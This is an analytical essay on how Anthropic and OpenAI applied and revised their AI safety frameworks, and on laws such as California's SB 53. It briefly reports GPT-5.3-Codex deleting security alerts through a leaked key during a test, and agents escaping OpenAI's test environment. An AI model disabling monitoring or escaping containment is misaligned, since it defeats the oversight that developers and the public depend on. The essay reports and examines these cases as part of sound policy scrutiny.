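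Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. Under its policy, the company had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it had evidence that the model was far enough below it. The tests on Opus 4 did not provide that evidence, so Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 and then check that the model did not need ASL-4, which is for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. It was confident that Opus 4 was well short of that. It described the ASL-3 measures as precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

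The same test results can lead to different decisions depending on where the burden of proof lies. To use invented numbers, suppose that after all the tests, evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. A company that adds safeguards only when it is 90% sure of danger would release the model without them, but a company that adds them unless it is 95% sure the model is below the threshold would have to add them. The two rules will lead to different decisions most often when test results are ambiguous, as they usually are near a threshold.

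The second rule also gives developers a reason to test well, because they need good tests to rule out danger and avoid the cost of safeguards. If they only had to act once danger was proven, they could save money by running few tests or weak ones. Some harmless models will carry protections they don't need under the second rule, but for a narrow filter on biology questions this seems well worth accepting. OpenAI reasoned in much the same way about hacking in 2026.

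The rule requires Anthropic to justify releasing a model with ordinary protections, which is a lighter requirement than having to justify releasing it at all. The rule's effect also depends heavily on what evidence the company accepts as ruling out danger. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped committing itself to particular tests, because fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious. It asked instead for an overall argument that a model was far enough below the threshold, and its own executives decide whether the argument succeeds.

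Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4 shows how much room for judgment this leaves. The model scored between 50% and 80% on both long virology tasks, a range in which Anthropic had said a model needs further evaluation. In the planning trial, participants used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic still decided that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, citing the lower uplift and Deloitte's view that the model performed much like Sonnet 3.7. It also said it did not expect more testing to change the outcome. The decision may well have been right, but the case for it is much weaker than "we ruled it out" suggests.

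### The security requirement changed eight days before release

Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the security standard. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to protect against. The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because it refers to access rather than skill. Under Anthropic's definition, an insider is sophisticated if they have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

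Anthropic's page of policy updates described this change as "a minor revision, amending a footnote". In the policy's changelog, Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause this. It added that only a relatively small number of employees could steal the weights. The policy also requires ASL-3 security for models that can automate the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic argued that the danger mostly does not depend on theft.

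The argument about biology is partly convincing, but it treats employees and outside attackers as separate dangers. A criminal group that takes over an employee's account gets that employee's access, and once stolen weights are published, anyone can use them. The second-person approval rule helps with this, though the revised standard no longer requires Anthropic to protect against a determined employee with access.

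Some critics suspected that Anthropic had changed the standard because it could not meet the old one. The timing makes this suspicion reasonable but doesn't confirm it. Anthropic may have met the old standard and found it too burdensome to maintain, or used temporary measures until the change. In the changelog, it gave reasons for narrowing the scope but did not say whether it had complied with the broader standard. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* later reopened the argument over whom the wording committed Anthropic to keeping out, including staff at the cloud companies that run its models.

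Before the launch, Anthropic had also dropped another promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 and its early-warning tests by the time it reached ASL-3. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Opus 4 came out without those tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. It also objected to the suggestion that it could change the policy at will, saying that changes need the board's approval.

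### What critics said about the tests

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that the companies' test reports mostly do not support their claims of safety. His main complaint was that when models get strong results, the companies seldom explain why those results still indicate safety. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, yet OpenAI treated it as below its High threshold without saying what score would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human performance.

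He made the same complaint about Sonnet 4. Anthropic kept noting that it was less capable than Opus 4, which does not show that it was safe. He also called two of Anthropic's thresholds absurd, those for the planning trial and the knowledge questions. The second does look very high, since an assistant that beats experts on half of a set of questions about biological weapons could presumably already help a novice a lot. One reader replied that high thresholds are defensible because real projects demand much more memory and continuous learning than tests do, so a good score overstates how useful a model would be.

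Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, and found a more basic problem with the planning trial. The internet group scored 25%, so reaching Anthropic's threshold for significant added risk, an uplift of 5, would have required a score of 125%. The system card does not give the grading range, but if scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached that threshold. The 2.8 threshold was reachable because it required a score of 70%.

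Ho and Berg thought a low score on a question-and-answer test was good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score was ambiguous because such tests leave out much of what makes weapons hard to build, including manual laboratory skill and access to equipment. They considered the virology troubleshooting questions the most informative of the common public tests, because they test practical knowledge that people rarely write down. They were less impressed by a test in which models look for errors inserted into published laboratory instructions, since an attacker could use the correct version.

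They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. These views are consistent because Anthropic had put the burden of proof on showing safety, so weak evidence of danger was enough to trigger safeguards when the evidence of safety was also weak.

Both criticisms apply at least as much to Anthropic's competitors, which published less. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) covered seven companies and listed a trial with human participants only for Anthropic, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier one for Meta's Llama 3.

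### Evidence published after the release

Anthropic defended its decision that September in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk* (2025). It noted that a planning experiment in 2023 had found no statistically significant benefit from AI, but that in a similar experiment with Claude 4 models, participants using the models wrote much better plans with substantially fewer critical failures.

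Anthropic also disclosed a small laboratory experiment from 2024, in which some participants used Claude and others used only the internet. It found no sign that Claude helped, but this is weak evidence about what AI adds, because there were only eight participants, the tasks were basic, and everyone did surprisingly well with or without Claude. If anything, the result suggests that laboratory work may be less of an obstacle for novices than sceptics assume, which would make the quality of their plans matter more. Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study to test this.

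Scores on the virology troubleshooting questions stayed far above the experts' 22.1%. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a third-party tracker, lists 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and 44% for o3. OpenAI had released o3 a month before Opus 4 and treated it as below the High threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI drew different conclusions from similar scores, though each also had other tests to consider.

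None of this showed whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it still listed among its main lessons that it is hard to tell when a model crosses a threshold, according to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports external review*.

### Which decisions the findings changed

Anthropic appears to have decided to strengthen Opus 4's safeguards before it had the model's test results. According to the activation report, after launching Sonnet 3.7, which had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready and to start learning how to run them. The system card instead says that being unable to rule out ASL-3 "led to" the decision.

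On this account, Opus 4 would probably have had ASL-3 protections even with somewhat lower scores. Anthropic's decision was mostly due to the finding about Sonnet 3.7 and the expectation that models would keep improving. This was instrumental use, since results from one model led the company to build specific safeguards for the next. It was also partly conceptual use, because Anthropic was acting on a view of where capabilities were heading. The evidence is fairly good but comes from the company itself, which described the plan publicly only when it launched Opus 4. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic says that at the Sonnet 3.7 launch it had acknowledged only a "very real possibility" that later models would need more protection.

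Opus 4's own results mainly made a voluntary precaution mandatory. Once Anthropic could not rule out the danger, it could no longer return to ASL-2 under its policy without better evidence.

Sonnet 4 scored lower than Opus 4, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2. This is weak evidence that the scores mattered, because Anthropic had planned the stronger protections for its most advanced model, which Sonnet 4 was not. The two models would probably have had different protections whatever their exact scores.

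There is no public sign that the findings changed whether or when Anthropic released Opus 4. Stein-Perlman had written that he did not expect test results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice. The Opus 4 case is evidence against his prediction about safeguards, but not about release. The ASL-4 tests had the most potential to delay the launch, because Anthropic had not yet specified ASL-4 protections and so could not have put them in place. Those tests had reassuring results, so the case does not show whether Anthropic would have held back a finished model.

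## OpenAI and Anthropic revise their own rules

Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards in response to Opus 4's test results only because its own policy required it to. Developers write these policies and can change them, so the same result may later require less. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Both companies gave serious reasons, and both made some requirements stricter. But some findings that would once have stopped a release or a training run no longer would.

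### OpenAI's framework in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined four levels of risk (Low, Medium, High and Critical) in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI planned to run the same tests on each model with and without safeguards, and to rate both versions. OpenAI would release a model only if the rating with safeguards was Medium or below, and develop it further only if that rating was High or below.

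In version 2, OpenAI kept only High and Critical, and stopped giving models a second rating with safeguards.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas with thresholds | Cybersecurity, the four kinds of weapon, persuasion, autonomy | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, AI self-improvement |
| Releasing a High model | Only if safeguards bring it down to Medium | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
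| Developing a Critical model | Only if safeguards bring it down to High | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards, then develop with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Forecast that a model will reach Critical | Same rule as for reaching it | Extra safeguards, but no stated halt |
| Outside checks | Independent audits, as often as OpenAI's advisory group specifies | Independent tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them |
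| A competitor's unsafe release | No provision | OpenAI may lower its requirements, on conditions |

OpenAI said it removed Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This was probably true. OpenAI said that every model so far had been safe to release because of its own limitations, so nobody had needed to reduce a model's risk from High to Medium. But Medium was the highest risk level allowed for any release, and OpenAI removed that limit shortly before it expected to need it. It wrote in the same document that its systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

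The ceiling was arguably badly designed. A dangerous model scores just as high on a hacking test if OpenAI sells it only to vetted customers or monitors accounts for misuse. OpenAI had allowed for restricted access as a safeguard in 2023, but rerunning the tests would not have shown its effect. Whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough is a better question, but the answer is much harder for an outsider to check because OpenAI decides what counts as enough.

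OpenAI also redefined the levels, raising some thresholds and lowering others. One 2023 criterion for rating a model Critical in cybersecurity was that it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which is close to impossible. In 2025, OpenAI lowered this to "many hardened real-world critical systems". It cited roughly this ability when it rated Astra Critical in September 2026. Under the old wording, Astra might have been rated only High unless it met the other criterion.

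In biology, by contrast, OpenAI loosened its rules. In 2023, a model that enabled anyone to make a known biological weapon was rated Critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it. The 2025 definition of Critical omits this item. The nearest equivalent, help for novices with some technical training, is rated High, which requires OpenAI to add safeguards before release. Similarly, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help was Critical in 2023. In 2025 OpenAI moved this ability to its research categories, where the planned response is to start tracking it properly.

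### What a Critical rating would have required

A model counts as Critical in both versions if tests during training show that, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to stop developing the model, except to make it safer, until safeguards brought it down to High. It would also have needed reliable evidence that the model would not start such attacks unless explicitly told to. To release the model, OpenAI would then have had to bring it down another level, to Medium. A Medium model might make a professional hacker more than twice as fast at important tasks, but could not develop valuable attacks on well-defended systems by itself.

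OpenAI might also have had to act before the model reached the Critical level. In OpenAI's worked example, staff discover a better prompting technique and forecast that a model will reach Critical when its training finishes in six months. The company stops training until safeguards are in place, and an outside audit confirms them before the model reaches Critical, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

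Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified Critical-level safeguards, and then have adequate safeguards in place while development continued. It could release the model once its leadership accepted that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. In making its recommendation, the advisory panel may consider dangerous models that other companies have already released.

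OpenAI kept the halt but removed the fixed point at which it could end. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical models. OpenAI had acknowledged this and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced that the framework would change, came out on 18 August, eleven days after the company determined that Astra might be Critical, so the people revising the rules already knew which model a strict rule would delay.

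### Persuasion

Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, a model was rated High for persuasion if its content could be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", with dramatic effects on elections. It was rated Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In one of its worked examples, OpenAI holds back a newly trained model rated High for persuasion until safeguards lower the rating to Medium.

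Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has no threshold for persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described this as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI gave a narrower explanation, saying that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It also said it would continue to ban political campaigning with its products and investigate influence operations.

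In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's case for removing persuasion from the framework "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society had to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He also reported a recommendation from OpenAI's own model o3 to restore persuasion at least as a research category.

That criticism seems right. OpenAI may be correct that a slow decline in public debate does not belong in a framework about thousands of deaths. But the 2023 definition of Critical persuasion risk also covered extracting secrets and controlling states, which could easily cause harm on that scale. OpenAI moved other dangers it could not yet measure well, including nuclear weapons, to the research categories, but not persuasion. A very alarming result on a persuasion test would therefore have no set consequence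 under the framework.

### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force when it released Opus 4, was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

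| Finding | Anthropic's commitment before | Anthropic's commitment after |
|---|---|---|
| The model significantly helps novices make biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better |
| The model greatly helps expert teams make new biological weapons | Stronger safeguards, probably ASL-4, specified before training or releasing such a model | Protections as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use, and policy advice to governments |
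| The model can do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security, and a case that risks from the model pursuing its own goals are acceptable | No threshold |
| The model could double the pace of AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar case | Security research, monitoring, alignment tests and an externally reviewed risk report, with no guaranteed level of safety |

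Anthropic dropped its promise to pause at the higher thresholds, where it had not yet worked out the safeguards. By 2026 the promise mattered mainly at those thresholds, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections in place.

In its place, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic has to explain in the report why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report.

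Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals such as recording all its critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for signs of trouble. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. Anthropic had issued four further versions of the policy itself by 8 July 2026.

### How close Anthropic's models were to the thresholds

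Explaining the change, Anthropic said that some models had "clearly approached" its thresholds, and that it was unsure whether they had passed them. Biology was the only example it described in detail. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

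This example seems to be mostly about help for novices, against which Anthropic already had protections. The same uncertainty at a higher threshold would have been far more disruptive. The old policy required Anthropic to show that a model was safe, and for Opus 4 this meant adding protections that the company could build. At the next threshold, an unclear test result could have meant pausing, because Anthropic had not defined the safeguards and was not sure it could build them alone.

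Anthropic wrote that it had not yet had to choose between pausing alone and continuing without adequate safeguards, but that this looked likely enough to prepare for. If that is true, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it expected that a finding would eventually require a pause, not to free a particular model from one.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that the US government had come to prioritize competitiveness over AI safety, so the company could not expect regulation to restrain every developer.

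This argument assumes that competitors would not slow down too, that a pause would not move governments to act, and that Anthropic does enough good at the frontier to outweigh the risk it adds. All three are hard to establish in advance. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund agreed that the problem was real. But they thought a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have spurred action on the problem. If Anthropic instead called the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and then defended a release, it would not get the same reaction.

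Anthropic also said that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that SL5, the strictest security standard in the report, was "currently not possible". That finding is relevant, but the next security standard in Anthropic's policy was closer to SL4, which protects against theft by states. A failed attempt to reach SL4, or a detailed estimate of its cost, would have been better evidence.

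Another of Anthropic's reasons, according to Williams and Freund, was that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. Doing so could have meant a pause or enormous security costs, so everyone interpreting an unclear result had a reason to read it as safe. A strict rule makes a finding matter more by attaching a heavy consequence to it, but that consequence also makes people less willing to report the finding. One remedy is to reduce the consequence, as Anthropic did. Another is to let somebody outside the company decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

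Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise to pause and follow through, keep the promise but use an escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

### Clauses about competitors

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, had an escape clause that covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause to cover any other developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press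 the US government to regulate.

Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised strong safeguards unless a competitor's behaviour gave it a reason to lower them. It now promises to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when Anthropic's protections are worse than its competitors' and it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Companies rarely have clear evidence about each other's unreleased models, so most of the time neither promise will apply.

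In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but the last one is weak if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

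A more general problem with judging each company by the risk it adds is that every company can correctly say its own release makes little difference, even when the releases together create a much larger risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that one unguarded model on the market creates a 5% chance of a disaster each year, and four create a 6% chance. Each company's model adds only about a third of a percentage point to the risk from the other three, although the four companies together have created the whole 6%.

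### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It also says that the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

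*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week and that the share sale raised over $81 billion. The signatories disagree about a great deal. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they include Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leading figure in a movement for faster AI development. Nate Soares, who also signed, runs an institute that has long warned of extinction from AI. They presumably agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved, but not on what the company should do instead.

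Anthropic did "weaken" its promise to pause, but "quietly" is mostly unfair to the February 2026 change, which the company announced and defended at length. "Quietly" better describes the May 2025 change, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4 and called the revision minor. The charge about branding is harder to dismiss. Williams and Freund, who are much friendlier to the company, also wrote that Anthropic had given the impression that its promise to pause was binding and had failed to correct people who believed it.

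### Telling learning from avoidance

A company may revise its rules because it has learned something or because it wants to avoid a burden, and it may publish very similar explanations in either case. It may also have both motives, as Anthropic more or less admitted when it said it wanted commitments it could achieve. But some evidence would make one motive more likely than the other.

A revision is less suspicious if the company makes it before anyone knows which model it will affect. By this standard, OpenAI's 2025 changes look better than its plan to rewrite the framework once Astra was close to Critical. Anthropic's 2026 change falls in between, since it came after some models had come close to a higher threshold but before any had clearly crossed it.

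The direction of the changes also matters, because a company that is learning should sometimes find that its rules were too lax. OpenAI lowered its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and began to require protection against misbehaving models before large-scale internal use of a High cyber model. Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the company's work and extended its reporting to internal models. Unlike dropping persuasion and the promise to pause, which only saved the companies trouble, these changes placed new burdens on them.

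Experience with the old rules would be stronger evidence than predictions about them. Anthropic had implemented ASL-3 and reported that it was feasible at reasonable cost, but it never defined ASL-4, so its view that the higher levels were unworkable was a prediction. OpenAI had also never tried to bring a High model down to Medium.

Companies could also apply the old rule alongside the new one for a year and publish both results. Anthropic could keep reporting whether its models can replace an entry-level researcher, and OpenAI could state what level a safeguarded model would have received under its 2023 rules. This would take little extra work where the tests still exist, and would show which decisions the revision had changed.

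Anthropic's argument about incentives can be tested too. If the threat of a pause made it reluctant to say that a model had crossed a threshold, it should now say so more readily, and it should sometimes rate the risk as high in its Risk Reports. If its results remain just short of every threshold even though crossing one now has far less serious consequences for the company, the old rule probably did not cause the ambiguity.

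## GPT-5.3-Codex and the laws that hold developers to published rules

A company that writes its own safety rules can usually decide how strictly to read them. Since January 2026, a California law called SB 53 has limited this freedom by requiring the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Within weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February.

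### What OpenAI found and which safeguards it added

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as the company's first with High capability in cybersecurity. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

OpenAI relied on three tests and had set a threshold for each. The model had to solve professional-level hacking puzzles, exploit flaws in real web applications, and carry out complete attacks on simulated networks. Every earlier model had fallen short on at least one test. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the first two, but it completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with 8. In one scenario, it set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key that OpenAI had left in a log file by mistake, used it to get into the alarm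 system, deleted the alerts and finished the task.

There was also evidence that the model was less dangerous than this suggests. Irregular, an outside security lab, tested it on a set of more realistic multi-stage attacks, and it completed none of them.

Because of the High rating, OpenAI applied safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, tracked suspicious accounts, and required heavy users of risky functions to prove their identity. These safeguards had taken months to build, and outside testers had begun attacking one of them in December 2025, so OpenAI probably expected a model to be rated High before it had this one's results. The UK AI Security Institute still developed a universal jailbreak in only about ten hours.

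The Midas Project's complaint was about a different kind of safeguard, one against misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It might, for example, sabotage their research or disable the systems that monitor it.

### The disputed words

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a table that lists the risks of each capability level in one column and the safeguards in another. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use by OpenAI's own staff. According to the risk column, a model able to get around OpenAI's technical restrictions could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But that explanation begins with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe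 harm, without human direction.

The Midas Project read the table as requiring misalignment safeguards for any model with High cyber capability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI read it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy. It had already said this in a note in the system card, where it called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to make it more explicit. After the accusation, a spokesperson said OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" because indirect tests and expert judgment had shown no long-range autonomy.

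The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one. The safeguards column specifies which kind of deployment it covers but has no condition about autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a model's lack of autonomy as one claim it could make to argue that its protections against misalignment are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI would have to make that argument in a safeguards report and could not use it to skip the report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, also said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

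OpenAI's reading has some support in the text, though. The reason given for the safeguards in the risk column depends on autonomy. A second table lists a misalignment report as the response to long-range autonomy, which also seems to support OpenAI's reading. But the entry reads "If a model has High or Critical capabilities", with no further mention of autonomy, so both sides can cite it.

Even on OpenAI's reading of its rules, the evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy was thin. The company admitted that it had no robust test of this ability and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already scored highest in the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI wrote that the network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress after tens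 of hours. None of this proves that the model had long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, which includes being able to manipulate people when an attack depends on it.

OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of the ability. If it had applied the same standard to autonomy as to cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards even on its own reading of its rules.

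OpenAI was already monitoring how the model behaved when staff used it, but only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. If the Midas Project's reading was right, OpenAI needed either faster monitoring or a good argument that the model was safe without it. The existing monitoring had given some sign that the model rarely misbehaved, which might have been part of such an argument.

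### What SB 53 requires

Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which are risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must not mislead the public about whether they are following it. They can change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

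SB 53 itself requires little of a developer that finds a dangerous capability. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. If the risk comes from the company's own use of a model, it sends a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps it confidential. The law sets no capability thresholds, requires no particular safeguard and gives the state no power to stop a release. An analysis of an earlier draft, written for the California State Assembly, noted that the draft did not "prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. A developer is therefore legally required to respond to a finding by adding safeguards or withholding a model only if it has promised to do so.

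Developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But a test result is not usually an incident. If a model breaks into a simulated hospital network, the developer would not normally have to report it, even though the test showed that the model could do great harm.

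The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and only the Attorney General can seek it. Lawmakers cut it from $10 million shortly before they passed the bill. A later analysis for the California State Assembly lists other late changes. One made developers' assessments of the risks from internal use confidential, so outsiders cannot check them in a dispute like this one, which concerns internal use. Another exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. That exemption might protect OpenAI's statement that it was complying, but not a failure to comply.

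Employees may be best placed to notice such a failure. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that staff who assess or manage risks are protected from retaliation if they report a violation. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection in the same late changes.

### Whether any authority has acted

In February the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the Midas Project's allegation. As of early December 2026, no authority is publicly known to have acted on it.

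California sued OpenAI in November over the intrusion at Hugging Face and similar incidents, in which agents running on experimental models escaped OpenAI's test environment. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. No court has yet tested these allegations.

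The older laws may have been more useful. Under nuisance law, a court can order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas the penalty under SB 53 is a modest fine. SB 53 could still matter in the case because unfair-competition law covers business practices that break other laws.

The escape was the sort of failure that safeguards against misalignment are meant to prevent. It involved later models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex needed those safeguards. But it makes OpenAI's narrow reading look less cautious than it did in February.

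In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, although it had lobbied against the original bill. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing models, and to strengthen security during development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might protect established companies from smaller rivals, but might also be necessary. Both seem plausible, and the request at least targeted a real gap, because SB 53 leaves precautions during development mostly to each company's framework.

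### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers above the same revenue threshold. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that these developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have tied dangerous findings directly to release decisions, but it was dropped when the governor negotiated a text closer to California's.

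Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar to California's law but will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described this in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor with access to internal documents could have asked to see OpenAI's evidence on long-range autonomy, which the Midas Project could not do. But an annual audit will often come months after the release it examines, and the auditor will still have to interpret the company's own framework to judge whether the company followed it.

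The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, describes the arrangement as self-regulatory. None of these deadlines covers what a company must do after a dangerous finding, and breaking a voluntary commitment carries no fine of its own. But a company that breaks a public promise may still face a consumer-protection suit like California's.

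### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making developers act on a dangerous finding regardless of what they have promised. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce any "systemic risks", keep the models secure, and report serious incidents. A provider that finds a serious danger therefore has a legal duty to address it, even if its own framework doesn't mention it.

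The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not specify what must happen after a particular test result, so much depends on what the Commission's AI Office considers adequate.

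The table compares what a dangerous test result triggers under each arrangement.

| | Publish or report | Add safeguards | Withhold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
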